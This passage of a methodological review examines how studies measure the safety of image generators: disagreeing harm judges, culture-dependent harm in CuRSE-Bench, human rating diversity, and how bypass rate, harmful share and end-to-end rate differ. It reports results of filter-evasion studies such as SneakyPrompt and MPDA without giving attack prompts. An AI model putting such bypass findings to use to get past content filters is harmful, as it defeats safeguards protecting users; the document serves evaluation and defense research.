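| Lexica | 0.202 | 0.276 | Janus, 0.200 |
| 4chan | 0.044 | 0.164 | TokenFlow, 0.080 |
| Template (short) | 0.420 | 0.543 | Janus, 0.390 |
| Template (long) | 0.360 | 0.485 | Janus, 0.313 |

The multimodal group still has the higher average on every set, which supports the researchers' claim that the trend is consistent. The ranking of individual models is less stable. Janus now scores below both diffusion models on both template sets, and TokenFlow does too on the short one. These sets have only 30 prompts each, so a difference of 0.02 amounts to six images out of 300. The scores themselves also changed, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rising from 0.280 to 0.383 on the long template prompts.

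Adding a second judge doesn't correct errors that both judges make. Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often produced damaged images, either garbled pictures or illegible text, when given complicated prompts. On 50 prompts from 4chan, 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, compared with at most 4.5% for any multimodal model. The Moderation API classified 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. The damage was about as common when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, so it was not a safety feature.

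Suppose 80 of 100 images are damaged and the judge flags 8 of the other 20. The flag rate is 8% overall but 40% among the intact images. MHSC would presumably pass most garbled pictures too, so its agreement with the API about the two groups doesn't show that the diffusion models are safer when they understand the prompt. Leng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to comprehension. Reporting the share of damaged images alongside the flag rate would let readers see how far damage could account for a low rate.

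### A correlation of 0.943

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, checked their judges for a different reason. While a generator is making a picture, their method repeatedly estimates the finished picture, scores the estimate for safety, and adjusts the vector that represents the prompt to improve the score.

For nudity, Na and colleagues used NudeNet both to compute the safety score and to grade the finished images. The method could therefore learn to avoid NudeNet's detections without avoiding nudity, for instance by producing bodies in styles that NudeNet tends to miss. To address this, they graded the images again with a separate classifier from the company Falconsai. The results differed in places, but their method still produced a higher share of safe images than its competitors at similar levels of faithfulness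 to the original pictures. The advantage therefore does not depend on NudeNet alone, although this check did not include human ratings.

Na and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main judge for violence and compared it with Q16. They calculated the share of images that each judge rated safe across various models and settings. The two sets of results had a Pearson correlation of 0.943, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. They took this as support for GPT-4o's reliability.

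The correlation compares totals, and judges can agree on totals while disagreeing about the images. In this invented example, two judges each examine 100 images at three strengths of steering:

| Steering | Flagged by judge A | Flagged by judge B | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Strong | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The judges' totals match, so the correlation is 1. But with medium steering the judges disagree about every image, and over all 300 images they agree on only 120, or 40%. Real judges are unlikely to differ this much, but a correlation of totals can't rule it out. The correlation would also be 1 if judge B flagged exactly half as many images as judge A at every strength, so it doesn't show that their flag rates are the same either.

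A wide range of settings makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because almost any reasonable judge can distinguish an unprotected generator from a strongly steered one. Closely matched methods are harder to tell apart, and Kil and colleagues found that Q16 and their vision-language model favored different methods for three of six kinds of harm. The correlation of 0.943 is good evidence that GPT-4o and Q16 respond similarly to large changes, but much weaker evidence that either can identify the better of two closely matched methods.

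The two judges were also similar in that the researchers asked GPT-4o the question that Q16 is named after. That question doesn't mention violence, so GPT-4o could answer "yes" to a picture that was offensive for some other reason. The safety score that steered the generator away from violence came from CLIP, and Q16 is also built on CLIP, so Q16 is a less independent check on the violence results than Falconsai's classifier is on the nudity results. Human labels for a sample of the violent images would have tested both judges directly.

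## CuRSE-Bench: harm that depends on culture

Human labels can settle a dispute between judges only if people agree on what a picture means. In China, a green hat on a man can suggest that his wife is unfaithful. In parts of Europe, two raised fingers with the back of the hand outward are an insult. Many people elsewhere would see only a hat and a greeting. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of such prompts to test whether automatic judges and filters miss harm that depends on local knowledge.

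The benchmark has 10,709 culture-specific prompts and 2,648 controls. A culture-specific prompt describes an everyday scene that has a harmful meaning in one of six regions: East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America or South America. A control describes something people anywhere could recognise as harmful, such as an armed robbery. The prompts cover ten kinds of harm, from hate and mockery to fraud.

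### How the prompts were made

Jang and colleagues began with 1,452 symbols, gestures and practices. Each needed at least two independent sources, such as catalogues of hate symbols, court cases or government reports. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked every entry (Cohen's kappa 0.73). A language model then turned each entry into about seven prompts.

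People also reviewed all the prompts. Student researchers kept those they judged harmful, and at least one native speaker from the region had to confirm each one. The 26 native speakers came from twelve countries. Two of them, a Brazilian and an Argentine, covered the 1,893 South American prompts. Nobody from Japan, France or Britain took part, although the benchmark includes all three countries. Because one person's confirmation was enough, the review doesn't show how many people in a region would consider a given prompt harmful.

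### The same judge with and without a region

In the main test, a model reduced each prompt to a structured description of its subject, object, situation, clothing and setting, and the judges assessed that description instead of an image.

All seven judges were the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions. Six each had instructions to answer as an anthropologist of one region, along with a paragraph about that region's history, customs and coded references. The seventh, the "culture-blind" judge, had no regional viewpoint. The instructions also specified a kind of harm, and each judge scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene would be an example of it. The regional scores therefore come from simulated viewpoints, not from people in those regions.

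| | Judge for the prompt's region | Culture-blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific prompts | 7.74 | 6.92 | +0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

The difference on culture-specific prompts was positive in all six regions, from 0.55 in Europe to 1.25 in North America. If the regional judges were just stricter overall, they would have scored the controls higher too.

But the culture-blind judge still recognized much of the culture-specific harm. It scored these prompts, which were supposed to look ordinary to outsiders, slightly higher than the openly harmful controls. The judge had been told which harm to look for, and its underlying model had probably learned about many of the symbols in training. Jang and colleagues conclude that a judge without the harm category would miss more than 0.82 points, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

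The controls also contain a different mix of harms, with no political or religious prompts at all. The other eight kinds allow a direct comparison of how much the regional viewpoint changed the score:

| Kind of harm | Culture-specific prompts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | +0.99 | −0.24 |
| Violence | +0.98 | −0.11 |
| Sexual | +0.90 | +0.70 |
| Mockery | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Privacy | +0.41 | −0.04 |
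| Disturbing | +0.13 | −0.29 |
| Self-harm | −0.29 | −0.10 |
| Fraud | −0.35 | −0.13 |

Over these eight kinds of harm, the average difference on culture-specific prompts is 0.62. The controls would average −0.01 if they had the same mix of harms, so the mix does not explain the contrast. The contrast is weak for sexual content, where the regional judges were also stricter about the controls.

The result also depends on the wording of the instructions. When all the judges were told to consider coded meanings and the regional judges were warned not to inflate their scores, the difference fell to −0.10. Jang and colleagues argue that the hint about coded meanings helped the culture-blind judge find them. If so, one sentence of general advice can help a judge find many of the meanings that a regional viewpoint would reveal.

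The adopted instructions still encouraged the regional judges to look for hidden meanings. To separate the effect of this encouragement from that of regional knowledge, the researchers changed only the paragraph of regional knowledge in the East Asian judge's instructions. The judge's average score for East Asian prompts was 7.67 with the East Asian paragraph, 7.45 with no paragraph and 7.16 with the European one.

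Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge explains the effect. The content of the paragraph does matter, since the wrong one lowered the score. But the right paragraph added only 0.22 points, while the main test found a difference of 0.95 for East Asia. The comparison is rough because the scores in the two tests don't match exactly, but it suggests that much of the 0.95-point difference came from the other instructions.

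Some prompts also involve symbols or themes that the regional judge's instructions mention. Removing every prompt with a possible overlap, about a third of the total, lowers the overall difference from 0.82 to 0.63 and the European difference from 0.55 to 0.25.

The researchers repeated the East Asian test with eight other models, and seven showed a clear difference. The effect with GPT-5.5 was 0.58 on culture-specific prompts and 0.25 on controls, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 0.82 and 0.18. The larger effect on culture-specific prompts therefore holds across models, but the near-zero result on controls does not.

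### What the filters let through

Jang and colleagues also ran a subset of the prompts through five image generators, which all used the same prompt filter and each had an image filter. Each cell below gives the bypass rate in percent for culture-specific prompts, followed by the rate for controls. The averages for controls and for the image filters are calculated from the individual results.

| Generator | Prompt filter | Image filter | Both filters |
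|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.9 / 92.1 | 98.9 / 96.4 | 97.8 / 90.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | 98.9 / 92.1 | 97.8 / 97.1 | 96.7 / 90.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 98.9 / 92.1 | 97.8 / 92.1 | 96.7 / 87.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 98.9 / 92.1 | 95.0 / 91.4 | 94.4 / 83.6 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 98.9 / 92.1 | 97.2 / 95.0 | 96.1 / 89.3 |
| Average | 98.9 / 92.1 | 97.3 / 94.4 | 96.3 / 88.1 |

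On average, the filters let through 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts, but they also let through 88.1% of the controls, whose harm can be recognised without local knowledge. The 96.3% therefore mostly reflects how little these filters block across the whole benchmark, and at most about eight percentage points are due to the prompts being culture-specific.

Jang and colleagues compare the 96.3% bypass rate with rates of 0.6% to 55.2% for attacks that other researchers designed to evade filters. Their undisguised controls also bypassed filters more often than those attacks, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of culture.

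A larger test ran the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which screens only for sexual content, on one image for each of the 13,357 prompts. The checker passed 99.2% of the images from culture-specific prompts and 96.9% of those from control prompts.

The results were different for Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model, which checked the text of the prompts. It blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that these overall rates don't show cultural blindness, and point instead to religious harm, where the model blocked only 37.1% of prompts. But there were no religious controls, so we can't tell whether the model often misses religious symbols from particular cultures or religious harm in general.

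### When passing a filter is a failure

A bypass normally counts against a filter because the filter should have blocked the request. In CuRSE-Bench, the filter should have blocked the request only if one accepts the target culture's reading of the scene, since Jang and colleagues chose scenes that look unremarkable outside the target region. For a user who wants a picture of a man in a green hat and has never heard of the insult, the filter was right to let the prompt through.

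The benchmark can't measure how often a stricter filter would block harmless requests, because its controls are harmful too. A filter that blocked every prompt would have a perfect bypass rate of 0%, even though it would also block harmless holiday pictures. A fairer test would include harmless scenes with similar hats and gestures, and would specify where the user is and how the picture will be used.

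People in a region may also disagree with the interpretation that the benchmark attributes to their region. Jang and colleagues removed symbols whose meaning they considered disputed, and dissent that a state censors but that isn't harmful in itself. They remain unsure about pictures of South American folk saints, some of which they had associated with crime. These saints have many law-abiding devotees, who could reasonably object to a filter that treated their religion as a sign of crime. The researchers call the current classification provisional.

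### What 637 people thought

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of ratings by actual people for 1,000 of the prompt-image pairs in Adversarial Nibbler. The study recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they personally found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Most pairs got more than 30 ratings in total.

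Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. But Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured pairs that earlier raters had disagreed about, so people would probably agree more about a random sample of generated images.

Ratings differed modestly between groups. The probability that a Black participant found the pair more harmful than a White participant did was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. All three differences shrank when participants estimated how others would react.

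Black participants aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive of the groups defined by both age and ethnicity. Their agreement with each other was 0.33, compared with 0.24 with everyone else. Even in this group, people disagreed a great deal. This is a problem for any judge meant to represent a whole region, since a single simulated anthropologist can't reflect the range of opinion there.

Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety evaluation by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pairs in that category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 as biased that everyone else passed.

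Existing judges were also weakest on bias. Adversarial Nibbler's professional raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 all rated 307 of those 450 pairs safe, and each missed many that the DIVE participants considered harmful. The professionals followed a policy while the participants gave their own opinions, so some of these misses may come from the two groups answering different questions rather than from errors. Rastogi and colleagues lacked demographic information about the professionals, so they couldn't separate the effects of training and background.

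DIVE also tests simulated viewpoints directly, by asking a small vision-language model to rate the pairs as a member of each group would. The model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the group's real ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.02 when the instructions named no group, but this doesn't show that imitation helped. The instructions that named a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, while the others gave only the range. That explanation of the scale may account for the higher correlation.

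This doesn't refute the regional judges in CuRSE-Bench, which used a larger model and a narrower question. DIVE also can't be used to check their verdicts for six world regions, because all its participants lived in the United States or Britain and the two datasets use different categories. DIVE counts Middle Eastern participants as East Asian, while CuRSE-Bench treats the Middle East as a separate region that includes Pakistan.

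### Nudes in art

People can also disagree about the purpose of an image. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The classifiers included OpenNSFW2, which is based on a model from Yahoo, and Private Detector, which comes from the dating app Bumble.

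| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues treat the first two columns as false-positive rates because they assume all artistic nudity is safe. Under a policy that bans all nudity, NudeNet's 34.7% would be its true-positive rate, and the other 65.3% would be images it missed.

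Private Detector flags the least art, but it also misses more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems to flag nudity less often in general rather than recognise art better. All three classifiers gave the same result for 60 of the 143 censored artworks, flagging 5 and passing 55. The result for the other 83 depends on which classifier is used.

Even after further training on WikiArt nudes and pornography, all three classifiers passed only about 60% of the censored art. Using CLIP to compare the images with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn" passed 84.7% of the censored art but caught only 82.8% of the pornography. The researchers suggest asking people to classify the same images, which would show how much of the remaining error reflects real disagreement about what counts as art.

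### One label or several

The main argument for a single label is that it makes results comparable. If two studies apply the same written definition, their rates at least refer to the same kind of content. People can also learn to apply a definition they don't share. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which groups of 20 people labelled 200 social media posts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally found a post hateful and 0.78 in a group given detailed guidelines.

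Under those guidelines, raters judged whether an image fit someone else's definition of hateful, and their own views may not have changed. High agreement shows that they understood the definition, but not that it is right for everyone who sees the images.

A majority vote can also hide who disagrees. Suppose 25 people, five from each of five groups, rate two images. All five members of one group call the first image harmful, and nobody else does. One person in each group calls the second image harmful. Both images get 5 votes out of 25, so a majority vote labels both safe. Only results broken down by group show that the first image may target a particular group.

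Separate labels are expensive, however. Paying DIVE's participants $22.50 each cost more than $14,000 for 1,000 pairs, whereas GPT-4V classified 1,000 images in UnsafeBench for $20. Small groups also give noisy results, and someone still has to decide which groups to compare.

A filter must either allow or block each request, so a bypass study needs one stated rule for what should have been blocked. The study can still publish the individual ratings behind that rule. Readers who prefer a different rule could then recalculate the result instead of accepting the majority's view.

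## Bypass rate and the harmful share among bypassed prompts

After deciding which images count as harmful, researchers must choose whether to divide the number of harmful images by all the prompts they submitted or only by those that got past the filter. This choice can reverse the ranking of the filters or methods they compare.

### Three rates from three counts

Let N be the number of prompts submitted, B the number that get past the filter, and H the number that get past it and yield an image the judge calls harmful. The bypass rate is B/N, the harmful share among bypassed prompts is H/B, and the end-to-end harmful rate is H/N. The last is the product of the other two:

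H/N = (B/N) × (H/B)

Suppose a study tests two methods of rewriting prompts, X and Y, on the same filter.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts submitted (N) | 100 | 100 |
| Prompts that passed (B) | 90 | 40 |
| Prompts that passed and gave a harmful image (H) | 30 | 32 |
| Bypass rate (B/N) | 90% | 40% |
| Harmful share among bypassed prompts (H/B) | 33% | 80% |
| End-to-end harmful rate (H/N) | 30% | 32% |

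The filter blocks most of Y's prompts, and X gets more than twice as many through. But a third of X's bypassed prompts yield a harmful image, compared with four in five of Y's. Y also has the higher end-to-end rate, though only by two prompts in 100, which could easily be chance.

The bypass rate measures how often prompts get past the filter, whether or not they were worth blocking. The harmful share is the proportion of those bypassed prompts that produce harmful images. The end-to-end rate measures how often a request like those in the test ends in a harmful image. A paper that reports only "success rates" of 90% for X and 80% for Y is comparing different quantities if the first is a bypass rate and the second is a harmful share.

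An end-to-end rate doesn't distinguish between blocked prompts and harmless images. With 100 prompts, a rate of 10% could mean that the filter blocked 90 and the other 10 all gave harmful images, or that it blocked none and 90 of the images were harmless. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which deals with written answers, reports a refusal rate alongside the unsafe rate to separate refusals from harmless answers.

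B and H also need counting rules. If a service has a prompt filter and an image filter, B could include every prompt that passes the prompt filter, or only those that pass both, which is how Jang and colleagues counted it. If each prompt yields several images, H could include every prompt with at least one harmful image, as in the per-prompt rate of Xue and colleagues.

*MPDA* (Peng, Jiang et al., 2025), a study of bypass methods, reports the bypass rate and the harmful share separately, so readers can recover the counts. On the commercial generator CogView, one method got 194 of 200 sexual prompts past the filter, a bypass rate of 97%. MHSC classified only 18 of the 194 as harmful, while XCloud, an image moderation tool, classified 104 as harmful. Another method got 170 prompts past the filter, of which MHSC flagged 24 and XCloud 68. The second method therefore has the higher end-to-end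 rate under MHSC (12% against 9%), but the first has the higher rate under XCloud (52% against 34%).

Much of the gap between the judges may arise because the study counted XCloud's "sexy" label as harmful, along with its labels for pornography and adult anime. In a test on another generator, "sexy" accounted for 76.7 percentage points of XCloud's 87.3% flagging rate.

Peng and colleagues also ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 without a filter, so every method had a bypass rate of 100% regardless of how well it worked. MHSC flagged only 26% to 39% of the sexual prompts, depending on the method. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the generator's training data, which excluded pornography. A harmless image after a bypass can therefore result from a limit of the generator rather than a weak prompt.

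The end-to-end rate measures exposure only for the mix of prompts in the test. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on image collections with different proportions of unsafe pictures. They tested each version on 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 harmless ones. The version trained on the unaltered collection produced unsafe images for 22.8% of the first group and 0.9% of the second, or 20.6% overall. If only one prompt in 100 had been meant to elicit an unsafe image, the overall rate would have been 1.1%, so 20.6% is a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary user.

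"Bypass rate" can also mean the share of images marked as harmful that a judge classifies as safe. *Going PLACES* (2026) uses the term this way. It describes a project in which people in the Global South looked for harmful output from image generators. ShieldGemma 2 classified as safe 55.5% of the images that these participants had marked as harmful. ShieldGemma 2 assessed the images afterwards and blocked nothing, so if the participants' labels are correct, the 55.5% is the judge's miss rate, or one minus its true-positive rate.

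### How the filter changes the harmful share

The harmful share covers only the prompts that a particular filter let through. Two filters let through different prompts, so their harmful shares cover different sets, even if the study submitted the same prompts to both.

For example, a filter might let through 60 of 100 prompts, 30 of which yield harmful images, a share of 50%. The developer then makes the filter stricter, so that it blocks 20 more prompts and the bypass rate falls from 60% to 40%. If all 20 would have yielded harmful images, 10 of the remaining 40 prompts still do, and the share falls to 25%. If all 20 were harmless, 30 of the remaining 40 yield harmful images, and the share rises to 75%. In the second case, the change blocks 20 harmless prompts without stopping any harmful images, and the higher share might mislead a reader into thinking that more harmful images were getting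 through.

A study of dialects produced a similar result with a real filter. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) collected 2,216 prompts from a benchmark of risky requests and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions, all in Standard American English. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in five other varieties of English, then ran all the versions through several text filters. The table shows what one open classifier, NSFW-T, let through in three of the six varieties. The counts are calculated from the paper's error rates.

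| Variety of English | Risky prompts passed | Harmless prompts passed | Bypass rate | Risky share among passed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 629 of 2,216 | 2,026 of 2,400 | 58% | 24% |
| African American Vernacular | 264 of 2,216 | 1,623 of 2,400 | 41% | 14% |
| Chicano | 529 of 2,216 | 1,350 of 2,400 | 41% | 28% |

The last column concerns risky prompts and not harmful images, but the arithmetic is the same. The filter was stricter with both dialects than with Standard American English, blocking more risky prompts and more harmless ones. Yet the risky share fell in one dialect and rose in the other. The two dialects also have almost the same bypass rate, with 1,887 and 1,879 prompts passed, but the risky share is twice as high in Chicano English. Nothing about the underlying requests had changed. (The dialect versions came from a language model and no native speakers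 checked them, so the figures may not hold for prompts that speakers of these dialects would write.)

The harmful share among bypassed prompts can't rank filters by itself. It is also a poor way to rank bypass methods, because each method gets different requests past the filter. A method that succeeds only with mild requests will have a low harmful share even if it preserves the meaning of every prompt. Comparing two methods only on requests that both got past the filter would remove this difference, but it might leave few requests.

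The generator's ability also matters. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11 generators 669 requests for pictures that could help someone cause harm, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. They counted refusals across all requests. Three vision-language models then rated each image from 1 to 5 for how fully it realised the harmful purpose. Separate ratings covered how usable the image would be for that purpose and how well it matched the request, regardless of safety.

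| Generator | Requests refused | Images rated above 4 for harm | Average match with the request (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 94.62% | 4.64 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 85.56% | 4.62 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 58.56% | 4.06 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 16.62% | 3.73 |

GPT Image 2 refused the most requests of all 11 generators but also had the highest share of harmful images. Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest and had the lowest share. With so few refusals, the filters can hardly explain this difference. A more likely reason is that GPT Image 2 is better at producing the legible text and sensible layout that a convincing forged document needs. Wan 2.7 Image looks safest by the harmful share, but that may change when its image quality improves.

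The denominator of GPT Image 2's 94.62% harm figure is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues say that the harm column covers only the images they assessed. But 94.62% corresponds to 633 of all 669 requests, and 633 is also the number of requests that GPT Image 2 did not refuse. The percentages for five other generators also correspond to whole numbers out of 669. If the denominator includes refused requests, 94.62% is GPT Image 2's end-to-end rate, and its harmful share among generated images is 100%.

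### Choosing the images before the filter acts

One way to avoid selection by the filter is to choose the prompts before it has any influence. Kim and colleagues did this for Safe Latent Diffusion and PromptGuard, two methods that change how Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes a picture. PromptGuard adds a trained safety signal to the vectors that represent the prompt.

The researchers first generated images without protection. They kept a pair of prompts, one in Standard English and one in dialect, only if a judge flagged both images. They then regenerated the images with protection, starting from the same random noise. Their "toxic bypass rate" is the share of these regenerated images that the judge still flagged. Because every prompt counted in the rate had produced a flagged image without protection, a method can't improve its rate by handling a different selection of prompts.

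For African American Vernacular English, LAION's detector still flagged 3.3% of the images with PromptGuard and 87.5% with Safe Latent Diffusion. MHSC flagged 11.2% and 64.4%, respectively. PromptGuard was far more effective by both measures at removing what the detectors had originally flagged. The percentages are not directly comparable between detectors, because each detector started from the set of images it had flagged itself.

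The rate for Standard English prompts depends on which prompts are selected at the start. With Safe Latent Diffusion and LAION's detector, it was 76.7% in the comparison with Indian English and 85.3% in the comparison with Jamaican English. Both comparisons used the same generator, protection, judge and original pool of prompts. Only the selection differed, because each comparison kept a Standard English prompt only if its dialect version had also produced a flagged image.

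These selections were also small. The published percentages are consistent with about 163 of 2,216 pairs for Indian English and 136 for Jamaican English. A rate based on these selections describes the requests that most reliably trigger LAION's detector, and leaves out any image that became harmful only after the protection was switched on. The approach also requires running the generator without its protection. Outside researchers can do this with Stable Diffusion, but not with a commercial service whose filters they can't turn off.

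### Few images behind a strict filter

A stricter filter leaves fewer images for the judge, which makes the harmful share less certain. If 5 of 100 prompts pass and 4 of them yield harmful images, the harmful share is 80%, but this figure is based on only five prompts.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. The simplest formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 45% to 115% here, and a share can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

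(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of prompts in the denominator, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 5, the interval runs from about 38% to 96%. If 80 of 100 passed prompts had yielded harmful images, the interval would be 71% to 87%.

The same test gives a much more precise end-to-end rate, because all 100 prompts are in the denominator. Four harmful results out of 100 give an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. The test therefore supports the claim that few of these prompts produce a harmful image, but it provides little evidence about the harmful share among bypassed prompts.

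The interval for the harmful share is 24% to 44% for method X and 65% to 90% for method Y, so the difference between 33% and 80% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The end-to-end intervals, 22% to 40% for X and 24% to 42% for Y, overlap almost completely, so Y's two-point lead is no reason to consider it more dangerous.

To judge 100 passed prompts at a bypass rate of 5%, a study would have to submit about 2,000 prompts. If no prompt passes, the harmful share is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero, so reporting it as 0% would be wrong. The measured bypass rate is then 0%, but after 100 attempts the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

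All these intervals assume that the prompts are independent. Twenty slightly different versions of one request may all pass or all fail, in which case they provide little more information than a single prompt. The intervals also account only for chance, not for the judge's errors.

### Using the filter as the judge

If a researcher runs Stable Diffusion with its safety checker on and then uses the same checker to judge the images that got through, the measured harmful share will be 0%, even if every image shows an execution. This is because the checker has already removed every image it would flag.

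*No Safe Dose* gives an idea of how much a single classifier can leave behind. Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard to remove unsafe pictures from their training data, which left 7.85 million images. According to LlavaGuard, none of these were unsafe. They then ran three other classifiers on the same images:

| Judge of the images that LlavaGuard passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0% |
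| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.2% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.5% |
| At least one of the other three | 14.7% |
| At least two of the other three | 1.0% |

The share of unsafe images left by the filter is between 0% and 14.7%, depending on how the images are judged. The true share is probably nearer the lower end, since most of the 14.7% comes from Llama Guard 3 alone and the other two classifiers rarely flagged the same images. But all four classifiers may miss some of the same unsafe images.

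Even if the judge and the image filter are different classifiers, they can make the same errors. Suppose 40 of 100 images are harmful and the filter catches 30, so 10 harmful images get through. The judge also catches 30 of the 40 when researchers test it on the unfiltered images. If its errors are unrelated to the filter's, it should catch seven or eight of the 10 that got through. But if both were built on CLIP and have trouble with the same painterly styles, the judge might catch 28 of the images that the filter caught and only 2 of the 10 that it missed. Its recall on the unfiltered images is 75% in both cases, but in the second it finds only a fifth of the harmful images that users would see. A judge's accuracy on unfiltered images is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on images that have passed a filter, so people should label a sample of the passed images.

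The harmful share measured with Q16 may be higher when Q16 also helped select the prompts. Part of the violent set that Peng and colleagues used consisted of prompts for which Q16 or NudeNet had flagged all ten images from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, and Q16 was then one of the judges. The tests by Kil and colleagues had the same overlap.

An independent judge can still miss most harmful images. Zhu and colleagues ran existing safety classifiers on 500 generated images that people had confirmed as harmful. LlavaGuard flagged 1.6% of them and ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6%. Llama Guard 4 flagged 14.6% when it received only the image, and 43.0% when it also received the prompt. A study of forged documents that used LlavaGuard as the judge would have reported almost no harm, because LlavaGuard was built to detect other things. Papers also need to state whether the judge received the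 prompt, since this changed Llama Guard 4's results so much.

### Similarity to the request

When a prompt passes and the image is harmless, the first three counts don't show why. The generator may have drawn a milder version of the requested scene, or the prompt may have lost its original meaning in getting past the filter. Measuring the similarity between the image and the original request helps tell these apart. If someone requests a bloody battle, a harmless image of soldiers standing in a field is still fairly close to the request, while a bowl of fruit means the request was lost.

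In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) relied on similarity instead of a harm judge. They counted a bypass only if the image also preserved the content of the original request, so their "bypass rate" is stricter than B/N. They compared sets of images using FID, a distance based on the average and spread of the images' vectors, where lower means more alike. The FID between the bypass images and unfiltered images made from the original prompts was 108, compared with 299 between real sensitive photographs and generated pictures of cats and dogs. Because FID describes whole sets, it can't show which images were harmful or how many.

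Yang and colleagues also reported separate bypass rates for the first use of a prompt and for its re-use. With Stable Diffusion's safety checker, the rate was 100% on first use and 69% on re-use. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, and the checker may flag the next one. With DALL-E 2, the rates were 57% on first use and 100% on re-use. The re-use rate can be higher because its denominator contains only prompts that had already worked once, so the increase doesn't mean that DALL-E 2's filter became weaker with repetition.

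Peng and colleagues separately measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the image and the original prompt. Their averages all lie between 0.26 and 0.34, so comparisons between methods rest on small differences. On sexual prompts with CogView, the method with the highest harmful share according to both judges had the lowest similarity, at 0.260. The method with the highest similarity, 0.288, had a harmful share of 14% according to MHSC and 40% according to XCloud.

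High CLIP similarity between an image and its request doesn't prove that the image is harmful, because CLIP compares the whole scene and the harmful element may be a small part of it. Suppose the request is for a nude woman reading under a tree in autumn. A picture of a clothed woman reading under that tree is harmless, yet it matches more of the description than a nude in an empty room, which breaks the rules. A study that reports similarity therefore still needs a judge of whether the images are harmful. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about their ratings of how well an image matches its request.

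Similarity is more informative for harmless requests, where a protective method should change little. Kim and colleagues measured how far an image's similarity to the request dropped when they switched the protection on, and counted a drop of more than 0.1 as over-censorship. For harmless prompts in Standard English, the over-censorship rate was about 20% under PromptGuard and 1% under Safe Latent Diffusion. For those in Chicano English, the rate under PromptGuard was 50%.

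PromptGuard thus achieved a very low toxic bypass rate, but considerably worsened the results for people who had asked for nothing harmful. A harmful share or an end-to-end rate for risky prompts would not have shown this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in similarity is a rough measure of censorship, because a blurrier picture, a new style or a different layout can also cause one. They therefore don't treat a large drop for any single image as a confirmed case.

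## When bypass results from different studies can be compared

Suppose one paper reports that its method produced harmful images for 65% of prompts, and another reports 40% for a different method. The higher rate alone doesn't show that the first method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same two percentages to distinguish description from inference. The 65% describes the attempts the researchers made, but calling the method superior is a claim about how it would perform with other prompts and other random draws, and the 65% is only an estimate of that.

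Their analogy is a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the standard drug are alive after three, the new drug may still be worse. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but not comparable, because two-year and three-year survival are different quantities.

### Matching quantities, valid measurements

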